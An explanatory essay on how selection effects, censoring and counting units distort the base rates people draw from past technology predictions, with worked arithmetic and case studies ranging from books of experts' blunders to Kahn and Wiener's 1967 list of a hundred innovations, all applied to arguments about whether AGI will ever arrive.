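# Selection effects in reference classes of predicted technologies

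## How a list of past predictions gives a rate of never arriving

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes people use to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case. To estimate the chance that a certain house will burn down this year, an insurer looks up the share of similar houses that burned down last year, which is called the base rate. Some people reason the same way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Many of the technologies that inventors, novelists and government planners predicted never arrived, and these people use the share that never arrived as a starting estimate of the chance that AGI never will.

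The comparison crops up in stronger and weaker forms. An essay from around 2020, *some examples of technology timelines*, includes among its scenarios one in which AGI is like flying cars, "possible in principle but never in practice". The economist John Quiggin prefers fusion: the subtitle of Quiggin (2026), *The Singularity has been postponed*, is "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". And the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes, complains that for a quarter of a century people have told him the fix is coming next year. (Only the flying-car version is about "never". The other two are about "late", and much of the trouble with this kind of argument comes from sliding between those words.)

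Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the public debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. They argue that the two camps disagree less about AI itself than about how to read the history of technological change. If that is right, it matters a good deal how people count past cases, and particularly how those cases got into the sample. Errors from that source are called selection effects.

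### One case, many classes

Some percentage of predicted technologies never arrive. AGI is a predicted technology, so the inference is that, with nothing else to go on, that percentage is the chance that AGI never arrives.

But AGI also belongs to several other reference classes. It is software, like speech recognition and machine translation, which people mocked for decades and now use daily. It promises plenty, as did fusion power, which is late, and electricity and mass production, which arrived. Novelists described it long before anyone could build it, as they did teleportation. Each of these classes has its own rate of non-arrival, and the facts about AGI don't determine which class is correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

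Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in some class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that versions of it also arise for rival theories, including ones that define probability as a degree of belief. Part of his answer is that every probability is fundamentally conditional. On this view, AGI has no single probability of never arriving, but one given that it is a piece of software and another given that it is a promise of plenty. This clarifies what the numbers mean, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't settle which of them should guide anyone's bets.

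Working forecasters choose reference classes by rule of thumb. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that measures how well AI systems forecast, includes a prompt that instructs a language model to choose a reference class and state a base rate before looking for reasons to go higher or lower. Its example is a new technology, whose chance of wide adoption within five years might be estimated from how quickly similar technologies spread. The prompt's advice is to make the base rate as specific as possible without losing confidence in the number. For AGI these two aims conflict, because a class of closely similar technologies has hardly any members, while a class with hundreds of members includes both contact lenses and teleportation. Tom Davidson's forecast of AGI, for example, spreads its weight over several classes.

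After choosing "predicted technologies" as the class, someone still has to decide which predictions go on the list, what each predicted technology is, and how much deployment counts as arrival. Defining the technology is harder than it sounds because words change meaning. Quiggin notes that once the features on ordinary chips measured tens of nanometers, people could apply the word "nanotech" to standard electronics, while purists kept it for the atom-by-atom engineering that Eric Drexler had promoted. Nanotechnology has arrived under the loose definition, but Quiggin found that very little had been achieved under the purists' definition. The arrival standard can be anywhere from one working prototype to common use.

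In the timelines essay, the share of technologies that have not arrived depends heavily on what counts as arrival. The essay lists eight technologies already in mass production or distribution (weather forecasting and mobile phones, for example), six that have seen some progress without becoming mainstream (among them virtual reality and solar sails), and four that exist only in stories and perhaps small demonstrations. If arrival means mass production or distribution, 10 of the 18 have not arrived, or 56%. If some real progress is enough, 4 have not, or 22%. The essay uses no particular method to pick its technologies and draws no sweeping conclusions, so neither figure estimates a rate beyond its own list.

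### When misses get onto the list more easily

Now hold the definitions and the standard fixed, and look only at who gets in.

Suppose people made 100 predictions, of which 70 have come true and 30 have missed so far, so the miss rate is 30%. A compiler who finds 30% of the misses and 10% of the hits ends up with 9 misses and 7 hits, a miss rate of 56%. If another compiler finds 10% of the misses and 30% of the hits from the same 100 predictions, the list has 3 misses and 21 hits, a miss rate of 12.5%.

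The general version takes one line of algebra. Let *q* be the true share of misses among *N* predictions, let *a* be the chance that a miss gets onto the list, and let *b* be the chance that a hit does. The list then holds about *Nqa* misses and *N*(1 − *q*)*b* hits. Divide one by the other, write *r* for *a*/*b*, and the result is

odds of non-arrival on the list = *r* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

If misses are *r* times as likely as hits to enter the list, selection multiplies the odds of a miss by *r*. With *q* at 30%, the true odds are 3 to 7; *r* = 3 turns them into 9 to 7, and *r* = 1/3 turns them into 1 to 7. The error doesn't depend on *N*, so a list ten times as long from a compiler with the same habits is wrong by the same amount, though it will probably look more convincing.

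If *r* were known, the selection effect could be corrected by dividing the list's odds of a miss by *r*. Suppose 80% of the predictions on a list missed, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If *r* is 3, the true miss rate is about 57%; if *r* is 10, it is about 29%. The list contains no information about *r*, because *r* depends on the predictions that the compiler left off. Finding *r* requires an archive that kept every prediction, and such archives are rare. Japan's national technology surveys come close, although they include a troublesome grade called "partially realized".

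There are reasons to expect *r* to be far from 1, some pushing it above 1 and others below. Salience bias is the over-representation of predictions that are striking, funny or famous, and a confident prediction that went badly wrong is often all three. Scientific American's *Use It Better* lists the worst technology predictions of all time, so it deliberately leaves out predictions that came true and can't be used to estimate a rate. Even the wrong predictions in such a list aren't all about technologies that never arrived. The column remarks that forecasters look most foolish when they have said that something *won't* happen, and in every error of that sort the technology did arrive. The World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* (2016) includes both Thomas Edison's 1911 prediction that truckloads of iron would easily be turned into gold and a 1920 claim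 that no rocket would ever leave the atmosphere. Edison's gold never arrived but the rocket did, so counting both as "failed predictions" would mix non-arrivals with arrivals.

Survivorship bias pushes the other way. It is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be seen. Histories of technology mostly start from a device that exists and work backwards to whoever thought of it early. The timelines essay begins its history of contact lenses with Leonardo da Vinci, who speculated about something related in 1508, some 380 years before the first glass lenses. People look up Leonardo's page because contact lenses exist. Ideas from 1508 that nobody ever built have no such histories. A list of predictions gathered from histories of successful inventions will therefore have an *r* well below 1, and may make prediction look easy.

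The formula is the same for two kinds of selection that should be treated differently. A compiler can favor predictions because they missed, or can favor bold predictions, which miss more often than timid ones. Choosing predictions because they missed is bias, while choosing them for boldness is closer to using a narrower reference class. Since AGI is about as bold a prediction as anyone has made, a list of bold predictions might be a better guide to it than a list of all predictions. But a reader who has only the finished list usually can't tell which the compiler did.

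### "Not yet" and "never"

Even if the compiler did everything right and *r* is 1, the share of predictions that have missed isn't the share that will never come true, because some are just late. Statisticians call this problem censoring. Observation stops before the outcome is known, so "not yet" and "never" look the same. For example, around 2020 the timelines essay listed text generation as not mainstream, based on a 2019 system that it described as impressive but imperfect. Regrading the list in 2026 would move that entry and reduce the strict non-arrival count from 10 of 18 to 9.

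Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for a long time, because some cancer patients relapse and some never will, and on the day a trial ends nobody can tell the cured from the not-yet-relapsed. Their tool is the mixture cure model, which dates from the 1940s and has since spread to credit scoring and engineering. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, set it out as a population in two parts, one that will never have the event and one that will have it sooner or later. Put the arrival of a technology in the place of relapse, and the model becomes

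share still missing at time *t* = π + (1 − π) × *S*(*t*)

where π is the share that never arrives and *S*(*t*) is the share of the others still to come at time *t*. Say that 15% of predicted technologies never arrive, and that at the time of grading 20% of the rest are still on their way. The missing share is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20, which is 0.32. So the list shows 32% missing when the permanent rate is 15%, and slightly more than half of the "failures" on it are going to arrive.

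Since *S*(*t*) can't be negative, the missing share can never be lower than π, so it is a ceiling on π. A fair list with 32% missing supports the claim that *at most* about 32% of such technologies never arrive. The ceiling depends on four conditions. The definitions have to stay fixed, because a grader who demands more of a technology each decade can push the missing share up again. A technology that arrived and then went away has to keep counting as an arrival. The list has to be long enough that luck doesn't matter much, and it has to be fair in the earlier sense. With *r* = 3, the odds formula turns the 32% into 59%, which is still a ceiling on 15% but too high to be useful. With *r* = 1/3, the result is less than 14%, which is below 15% and so no longer a ceiling.

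The missing share puts a ceiling on π, but estimating π itself is much harder. A missing share of 32% is consistent with π = 15% and a fifth of the rest still outstanding, with π = 0 and 32% late, or with π = 32% and nothing left to arrive. One grading cannot distinguish these cases. Several gradings over time might, because the missing share would keep falling toward zero if π were 0, but would already have stopped falling if π were 32%.

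Medical researchers look for that stop in a Kaplan–Meier curve, which plots the estimated share of patients who have not yet had the event. A curve that flattens out well above zero suggests that some patients never will. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues give the example of a leukemia trial that followed patients for about 7.3 years. No events occur for more than a year before the end, and the curve has a long flat stretch. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve is still falling and has no flat stretch. Formally, follow-up must outlast the slowest of the cases that will eventually have the event. Otherwise, cases that will have the event later and cases that never will are, in their words, "observationally indistinguishable", and the data do not determine how large the second group is.

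How long is long enough? One test that they describe, by Selukar and Othus, divides *S*(*t*) by the whole missing share and asks for a result below 0.05. In the example above the result is 0.20/0.32, or about 0.63, which isn't close. With π at 15%, the list would pass only once *S*(*t*) had fallen below about 0.8%. Suppose that the late technologies arrive at a steady yearly rate and that it took 50 years for *S*(*t*) to come down to 20%. Then it takes about 150 years from the date of the predictions to reach 0.8%. (A steady rate is also a generous assumption. If the easy technologies come first, the tail is longer.)

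Yuen and Musta, in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024), warn that judging by eye whether the curve has gone flat is often ambiguous and leads people to overestimate the share who are cured. For technologies, that would mean too high a rate of never arriving. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) addresses the same problem with a test that fits a model, estimates the level where the curve should eventually flatten, and measures how far above that level the last observed value sits. In the running example the gap would be 17 points. But the test only works if the model has the right shape, and there is little reason to trust any particular shape for a few dozen very different technologies. Even in medicine, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues report, researchers who fitted cure models to six cancer trials, each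 at two follow-up times, found that the early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in no predictable direction.

A grader who writes "never" beside an entry nearly always means "not so far, and I'd be surprised if it did arrive". Medicine can use "cured" in a similar way, where the patient's yearly risk may have become negligible but they aren't necessarily immune. For technologies, this weaker meaning is about the best available, except in cases like perpetual motion, which physics rules out. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) explains that showing one design for a technology will fail is nowhere near enough, because all possible designs have to fail, including the ones nobody has thought of yet.

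### One technology or fifty predictions

People predict some technologies once and others every year for half a century, so predictions outnumber technologies. The arithmetic so far has treated the two numbers as equal.

Suppose nine of ten technologies arrived after a single prediction each, and the tenth is still missing after fifty predictions. The missing share is 1 in 10 when counted by technology, but 50 in 59, or 85%, when counted by prediction. This is the odds formula again with *r* = 50, since the missing technology appears on the list fifty times as often as each of the others. Counting by prediction consistently gives extra weight to technologies that haven't arrived, because people keep making new predictions about a technology while it is late and mostly stop once it exists.

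Counting each prediction separately also makes a small sample look large. Fifty missed predictions of fusion power all failed for the same reasons, so they are not fifty independent pieces of evidence about whether predicted technologies arrive. If a fusion plant ever supplies a city, "never" will be wrong for all fifty at once. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* mentions failed AI predictions about self-driving cars "in 1958" and "in 2016". Whether those count as one failure or two depends on the question someone wants to answer.

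Counting by prediction is the right method for some questions, such as how far to trust a researcher who promises AGI within five years. Marcus's quarter century of "next year" is fair evidence on that question, but weak evidence on whether a technology will ever arrive. The people behind a 1954 demonstration that translated some sixty Russian sentences into English claimed that machine translation would be a solved problem within three to five years. They were badly wrong about the date, but machine translation is now on millions of phones.

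Predictions about AI don't all refer to the same technology. *AI timeline predictions*, an analysis of dated forecasts of AI, uses the predicted dates without adjusting for whether the forecaster meant partial AI, which falls below human level, or superintelligent AI. There were few forecasts of either kind, in about equal numbers, so this may not distort the dates much. But someone who used the same collection to calculate what fraction of predictions had come true would be counting several different technologies as one.

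The unit can also be a country. The timelines essay counts 34 countries that have tried to get a nuclear bomb, of which 9 succeeded and 25 failed, a success rate of about 26% (or 32% without the 6 failures whose history is uncertain). That is a sensible reference class for estimating whether the next country to try will succeed, but a terrible one for estimating whether nuclear weapons would ever exist, because a single success settled that in 1945 regardless of the 25 failures. Whether AGI ever arrives is the same kind of question, because one success is enough no matter how many companies and countries fail.

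## Collections of famous wrong predictions

Most people who argue from past predictions probably haven't drawn up their own list. They remember the general impression left by a book of experts' blunders or a web page about promised futures that never came. The books describe things that happened after an expert called them impossible, which makes it seem that everything arrives sooner or later, while the web pages make it seem that hardly anything does.

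### Experts who called it impossible

*The Experts Speak*, a well-known book of blunders, began with an appeal to the public. In *Navasky’s Satire*, Ralph Nader told his readers that the magazine editor Victor Navasky had started an "Institute of Expertology" and wanted people to mail in examples of failed expertise. Navasky supplied a few of his own, including an astronomer royal who thought that space travel was "utter bilge", but he didn't ask for examples of experts who had been right. The expanded edition, by Christopher Cerf and Navasky, has a couple of thousand errors on subjects from economics to the sexes, so technology is only a part of it. A typical entry on technology, which the bookseller AbeBooks picks out, quotes Albert Einstein as saying that there was not the slightest indication that nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. The editors add short descriptions of what happened.

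An expert's claim that a technology is impossible counts as a blunder only once the technology works, so every technology that gets into the book this way has arrived. The non-arrival rate among them is 0% whatever the true rate is (in the odds formula, *r* is zero). The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called this sort of mistake a "failure of nerve" in *Profiles of the Future*, and any collection of such failures also has a non-arrival rate of 0%.

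Collections of famous wrong predictions leave out the experts who said "impossible" and were right. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that impossibility results are predictions too. The law of conservation of energy, for example, predicts that no perpetual motion machine will ever work, and that prediction has an excellent record. Someone deciding how far to trust an expert who calls AGI impossible needs to know how often such experts have been right as well as wrong, but the collections include only the wrong predictions.

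### Deadlines that passed

Web archives of missed predictions select the other way, and their compilers are fairly open about it. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes a prediction if a notable, named person made a falsifiable claim about AI or automation and the deadline had passed unmet by August 28, 2026. Keenable calls the list "a curated sample, not a census". Its 23 entries, one per person, have a 100% miss rate because only missed predictions were eligible.

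Jake Cuth (2026), in *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly*, gathered technology predictions from 1940 onwards that named a year. He writes in his caveats that the archive collects predictions that came due unfulfilled, and that successful ones exist but "don't make a compelling archive". His main conclusion is that smart and well-funded people consistently underestimate how long it takes to bring a hard technology to scale. That may well be true, but an archive selected this way would support that conclusion however often such predictions failed. Even if only one in twenty dated technology predictions since 1940 had missed, there would probably still be more than enough misses to fill it.

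A technology can also miss its predicted date and arrive later. Keenable grades predictions only by their deadlines, and states that a later arrival would not make a prediction correct. Three of its 23 entries are about chess, which computers now play better than any human. Another is a 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That forecast remains a miss even if the share reached 90% the week after the deadline.

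Cuth does better here, since one of his five grades is "fulfilled-with-delay". He also separates "did-not-happen" from "did-not-happen-yet", though censoring means the grader has to guess in most cases. He estimates that about 20% of his entries, or about 16 of the 82, need a judgment call on what "fulfilled" means, which is enough to move a rate by up to 20 percentage points.

It also matters which prediction is chosen to represent a person. Keenable has one entry that was too pessimistic, from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers could not play competent chess and then lost to a program called MacHack in 1967. Armstrong and colleagues considered Dreyfus's criticism of AI as a whole and judged it very prescient, far more so than the proposal for the Dartmouth conference, a founding event of AI research, which by all reasonable measures should have been more reliable.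 Both assessments are fair, and Keenable itself notes that parts of Dreyfus's broader critique held up. But an archive that takes only one prediction per person, and only predictions that missed, can include Dreyfus only for something he got wrong.

Some collections have titles about failure but also include successful predictions. The science-fiction author Gregory Benford and the editors of *Popular Mechanics* collected the magazine's predictions from 1902 to 1969 in *The Future That Never Was*. Peter Turchin notes in *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* that this title suggests most of the predictions failed, although some succeeded spectacularly and many fell in between. One success dates from 1937, when the magazine showed a ham sandwich cooking in high-frequency radio waves and said the method "may be common in the home of the future".

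Even the failed predictions Turchin lists are less clear than they look. He calls a 1951 prediction of a two-person helicopter for the family lawn "a complete flop", but a reader replied that a personal helicopter, the RotorWay Scorpion, did exist, and that the trouble was its cost and the license it required. Whether the Scorpion counts as an arrival depends on the arrival standard. Another example, from 1950, is a train in a vacuum tube that would cross the United States in about an hour. The physicist Irving Langmuir had said that there was "no fundamental reason" why people could not travel at such speeds. He may have been right about the physics, and his claim is a failed prediction only if "could" is taken to mean "will".

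### Doubtful quotations

Retelling often changes a prediction in that way, and some famous predictions may never have been made in the form that people repeat. Keenable's online archive includes a quotation that a magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, though Keenable notes that he later disputed both its accuracy and its context. The quotation goes back to a 1970 article by the journalist Brad Darrach. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites that article on its first page as its example of a claim that AI is just around the corner.

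The same paper contains an even more poorly sourced quotation. Armstrong and Sotala open their discussion of types of prediction with "There will never be a bigger plane built", which they credit to a Boeing engineer talking about the 247, an airplane for ten people. The 2014 follow-up repeats the line. Neither paper gives the engineer's name, a date or a source. Somebody may have said it, but readers can't verify that from these details, and people tend to repeat lines like this without checking them.

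People who retell predictions probably make them sound more definite more often than they invent them outright. Keenable warns that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was estimating the most likely date and not making a promise, that Mark Zuckerberg had described his forecast as a goal, and that Alan Turing had made his conditional on computers having a certain amount of memory. Cuth marks some of his entries as paraphrases, and says that the ones from before 2010 are particularly likely to be. Dropping an "if" or a "probably" makes a prediction more likely to count as wrong. This adds failed predictions to an archive of promises, and it can add technologies that arrived to a book of experts who said "impossible", by turning a doubter into someone who said "never".

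### Why an undated prediction vanishes when it fails

Before anyone can collect a prediction, somebody has to remember it or come across it. In *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, Madey and Gilovich (1993) ran four experiments on how expectations affect which outcomes people remember. Participants read what they believed was a student's diary, which described prophetic dreams and daily events. Some events confirmed a dream and others contradicted it. For example, after dreaming of terrible failure, the student asks someone for a date and is turned down in one version but accepted in the other. After a short distracting task, participants wrote down as many pairs of dream and event as they could. They remembered two or three times as many confirmed pairs as disconfirmed ones.

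Those figures come from *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences* (Watt, Ashley and colleagues, 2014), which repeated the diary experiment in Edinburgh with 85 people, mostly undergraduates. The diary contained eight dreams, four paired with an event that fit and four with one that didn't. Madey and Gilovich had checked beforehand that both kinds of event were equally vivid and memorable. After spending five minutes listing words that begin with a given letter, participants recalled on average 2.09 of the four confirmed pairs and 0.86 of the four disconfirmed ones. The gap was no larger among believers in the paranormal than among skeptics.

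Madey and Gilovich found that people remembered confirming and disconfirming events more equally if they knew when the relevant event was likely to occur. Their fourth experiment suggests that this is because people who had no date spent longer processing events that confirmed the expectation, while those who had one divided their time more evenly.

This could also happen outside a laboratory. Suppose a fortune-teller tells a man that he will run into an old friend, but doesn't say when. If he does, he'll remember the prediction. On the days when he doesn't, nothing reminds him of it, and it never fails because it has no deadline. If she had said "on Friday", he would know by Friday night whether she was right.

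Predictions of technology come with or without a date. Somebody digs out an undated prediction such as "People will one day cook with radio waves" when microwave ovens appear, but nobody would have a reason to do so if they hadn't. Adding "by 1965" gives people a date on which to check whether the technology exists.

The effect on a list can be large. Suppose people predict each of 100 technologies twice, once with a date and once without, and 40 arrive on time, 45 arrive late and 15 never arrive. After all the late ones have arrived, someone compiles one list from the undated predictions and another from the dated ones. Of the undated predictions, 85 have come true and 15 have missed. If the compiler's memory is as lopsided as that of the Edinburgh students, a miss is 0.86/2.09, or about 0.41, times as likely as a hit to get onto the list, so misses make up about 7% of it. Of the dated predictions,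 60 have missed, because late arrivals also count as misses. If the compiler remembers dated hits and misses equally well, misses make up 60% of the second list. Neither figure matches the 15% of technologies that never arrive.

The 0.41 is a poor guide to what an editor remembers when looking back over fifty years, because it comes from students who read someone else's diary and waited five minutes. Other experiments also differ on which outcomes people remember best. In *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, people who had made an explicit prediction best remembered the outcomes that fit it closely and the ones that violated it badly. People who saw the outcome before saying what they would have expected remembered it less well the more surprising it was. *The reciprocal relationship between episodic memory and future thinking* reports better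 memory for outcomes that fit what people knew of a person's character, but also cites two meta-analyses of social memory that found the reverse, at least in tasks without predictions. The only part of the argument that these problems don't weaken is that an undated prediction has no day on which it fails.

A deadline may not make people even-handed about technology either. In 1955 Alex Lewyt, the president of a vacuum cleaner company, said that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably be a reality in ten years, which anyone could have checked in 1965. But the University of Surrey's *Nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners will probably be a reality in 10 years* still quoted him 55 years later, presumably because the idea is funny. This salience bias may push *r* well above 1 for dated predictions, and then the 60% in the example would be too low.

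Writing predictions down before their outcomes are known avoids relying on memory. Watt and colleagues report that about a third of people say they have had a precognitive experience, and that dreams play a particularly important part in these experiences. In 1933, Besterman asked people to record their dreams on waking and mail him a copy. In his first series, which lasted eight weeks, 2 of the 265 dreams looked at least moderately prophetic.

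### Samples that keep the hits

People printed many technology predictions in the 1890s, so a historian can grade both the ones that came true and the ones that didn't. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared what Americans had predicted in those fifty years with what had happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true.

That is a much worse record than the books of blunders suggest for technology and a much better one than the web archives suggest, but it still isn't a non-arrival rate. Wise included predictions about the *effects* of technology, which were significantly less accurate than the predictions of technological change itself and so lower the overall accuracy. He also included predictions that things would stay as they were, and when one of those fails, it often means that a technology arrived. He graded leniently,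 since "in the process of fulfilment" includes things that hadn't fully happened. He graded the predictions 36 to 86 years after they were made, which leaves less room than most lists do for predictions that could still come true, but doesn't rule them out.

Wise's other results contradict some of the lessons people draw from the anthologies. Predictions of change and predictions of no change did not differ significantly in accuracy, although failed predictions that something won't happen look foolish afterwards. Experts in a particular technology were no better at predicting it than anyone else, and general technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all. A book of experts' errors can't show whether experts are worse at predicting than other people, because it leaves out the experts who were right and the laymen who were wrong.

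Armstrong and Sotala analyzed the early systematic collection of AI predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would come. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if there was one, and the median for a group of experts.

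Armstrong and Sotala used the result to test two popular theories about AI forecasts. One is that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other theory, that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, had more support. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which they call weak evidence. Their stronger claim, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, is more doubtful, because later work on the institute's data found differences between groups of forecasters.

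By 2012, 15 of the 95 dates had passed, and all 15 predictions had failed. Like the repeated predictions of fusion power, all 95 concern a single technology, so the failure rate among those that have come due stays at 100% until the technology arrives. The rate so far would be the same whether it arrives next year, next century or never.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the failed predictions were similar to the rest in how far ahead they placed AI, and took this as a hint that newer forecasters were making the same mistakes as older ones. That comparison has a selection effect. A 1990 forecast that named 2040 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed group must consist of older predictions and ones with short horizons. With only 15 failed predictions, it's hard to say what the similarity means.

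### Who publishes forecasts of AI

Even a complete search of published predictions misses the ones people never published. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, argues that this makes the predicted dates for human-level AI too early. How soon someone expects it depends partly on what they know and partly on other things, such as a hopeful temperament. Hopeful people are more likely to go into AI research, and the most hopeful of those are more likely to work on AGI. The people who know the subject best are therefore more optimistic than a random person with the same knowledge would be.

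AI Impacts found that groups publish predictions at different rates, so one group's optimism can distort a collection. Of the 41 statements since 2000 in its dataset, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. Cuth suggests that predictions about technology in general may also be filtered because people with confident timelines get the headlines, speaking invitations and funding, but he doesn't measure this effect.

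AI Impacts found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The gap between AI researchers and other people looked like several decades more, though the samples were small and hard to classify. AI Impacts treats these gaps as roughly the most that selection could account for.

AGI researchers might expect AGI sooner because they know something others don't, in which case correcting for their early dates would be a mistake. AI Impacts accepts that this is hard to rule out, and adds that wishful thinking or bad planning could produce the same gaps without any selection. Some of the gap might also arise because people who stay out of the field are too pessimistic. The selection argument applies only to forecasts that depend on personal judgment. Temperament has less influence on a date derived by an explicit procedure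 that others can check.

Suppose this self-selection effect is real and makes forecasts twenty years too early, and that AGI will arrive in 2050. Forecasters who would otherwise have said 2050 say 2030, and from 2031 the web archives fill with missed deadlines for a technology that is still coming. Self-selection of this kind makes the technology arrive later than predicted, but it gives no reason to think that the technology won't arrive.

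A collection of dates also leaves out people who think AI is impossible, such as the philosopher Dale Jacquette, whose 1987 paper Armstrong and Sotala cite at the start of theirs. Someone who expects AI never to arrive has no year to give, and so can't be among the 95. The median date in such a collection is the median among people who expect AI to arrive, and adding more dates won't reveal how many people expected that it never would.

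## Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, graded by different people

The compiler of a book of blunders or a web archive picks entries after seeing how they turned out. One way to avoid this is to grade every entry on a list published in advance. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a famous list of a hundred innovations, with 2000 as the deadline for their arrival.

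Kahn and Wiener published their list in 1967, so nobody can add or remove forecasts in hindsight. Even so, people who have graded the forecasts got different answers, and none of the answers is a rate of permanent non-arrival.

### How the hundred entries got there

Kahn was a nuclear strategist who turned to long-range forecasting in the mid-1960s. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a thirty-member Commission on the Year 2000 in 1965. The Commission asked Kahn, who was a member, to compile likely and possible developments as a starting point for discussing policy. In the resulting book, *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser still treats their list of a hundred areas as a set of predictions, because they call innovation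 in those areas "probable".

In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) say that they listed an item only if innovation in its area was almost certain to occur and the item was important enough to make a significant change by itself. They wrote that none was "merely an obvious minor improvement". They thought most people would see the first 25 as progress, while the next 25 were controversial. They included the last 50, half the list, because the items were interesting and to show that anyone could produce a hundred such items "fairly easily".

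Choosing items that looked nearly certain probably lowered the miss rate, while requiring significance and filling the list to a round hundred probably raised it. The standard for "nearly certain" was also fairly low. In the book, Kahn and Wiener say that for each item one can find "a responsible opinion" that it is very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. An item could therefore be included on the basis of one responsible opinion, even if Kahn and Wiener doubted it.

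Kahn and Wiener put their less likely candidates in two other tables. One has 25 possibilities, and the other has ten radical ones that they did not believe would occur by 2000, "or perhaps ever". A grader who uses all three tables has 135 entries instead of 100. If 45 of the first hundred arrived and none of the rest did, the share that arrived falls from 45% to 33%. The ten radical possibilities would then count as failed predictions, although Kahn and Wiener had predicted they wouldn't happen by 2000.

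Some of the hundred entries also overlap. Human hibernation appears twice, once for hours or days and once for months or years. Many entries are also worded so loosely that they could hardly fail. In the 1967 article, 21 of the hundred begin with the word "new", as in "new techniques in adult education", and some such techniques were very likely to appear within 33 years.

### Eight judges and an average

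Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list soon after the deadline. Muehlhauser describes the method. Eight experts from a range of scientific fields, some with industrial and some with academic backgrounds, independently gave each forecast a number:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has materialized.
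3. "Not Yet": it might occur but hasn't so far.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight numbers and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. The best-rated entries were cheap high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many applications. The worst-rated were the two kinds of hibernation, nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and inexpensive ground-based missile defense.

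Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They called the 25 possibilities in their second table even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which Muehlhauser converts to chances of about 17% to 83%. Since they considered those items substantially less likely than the main hundred, they should have given each of the hundred a chance above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He also points out that nobody polled other experts about the hundred items in 1967, so it is hard to say how surprising each forecast was.

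Muehlhauser reports that the judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, so the 45% depends on who sat on the panel. They agreed most about entries with a plain meaning, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Part of the disagreement was therefore probably about what Kahn and Wiener had meant, which knowing more about the year 2000 would not resolve.

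### What the other 55% consists of

Three of Albright's five grades are for forecasts that had not come true. The judges used one of them, "Not Yet", for things they thought might still happen. The other two, "Oops" and "What?", are closer to "never", but they too apply to forecasts that had a deadline. The result therefore doesn't show that 55% of these technologies never arrived.

Albright's average hides how the 55% divides between these grades. If all eight judges say "Not Yet", the average is 3. If four say "Okay" and four say "Oops", the average is also 3, although none of them thinks the technology is merely late. The grades are also ordinal, so their numbers give an order but not distances, and the step from "Okay" to "Not Yet" may not be the same size as the step from "Oops" to "What?". Muehlhauser concedes that averaging them is technically inappropriate. He guesses that this doesn't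 change the overall picture much, but he did not have the raw data to check. He may well be right about the 45%, but the average still doesn't show how many of the misses were permanent.

The pass mark also causes problems. Eight grades of "Okay" average 2, so the forecast passes. If one of them changes to "Not Yet", the average becomes 2.125 and the forecast fails, even though seven of the eight judges say it came true. Four grades of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" also average 2, so that forecast passes even though half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. This is because "Bingo" and "Okay" differ in how impressive the prediction was, so a forecast that came true but impressed nobody fails if one judge disagrees.

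The grades also depend on when they were made. One of the hundred entries is recoverable boosters for economic space launching. The space shuttle's boosters were recoverable, but the shuttle was expensive, so a judge in 2002 could fairly have written "Not Yet". SpaceX has since made landing and reusing boosters routine. This is another case of censoring, and a regrading today would count some of the 55% as arrivals.

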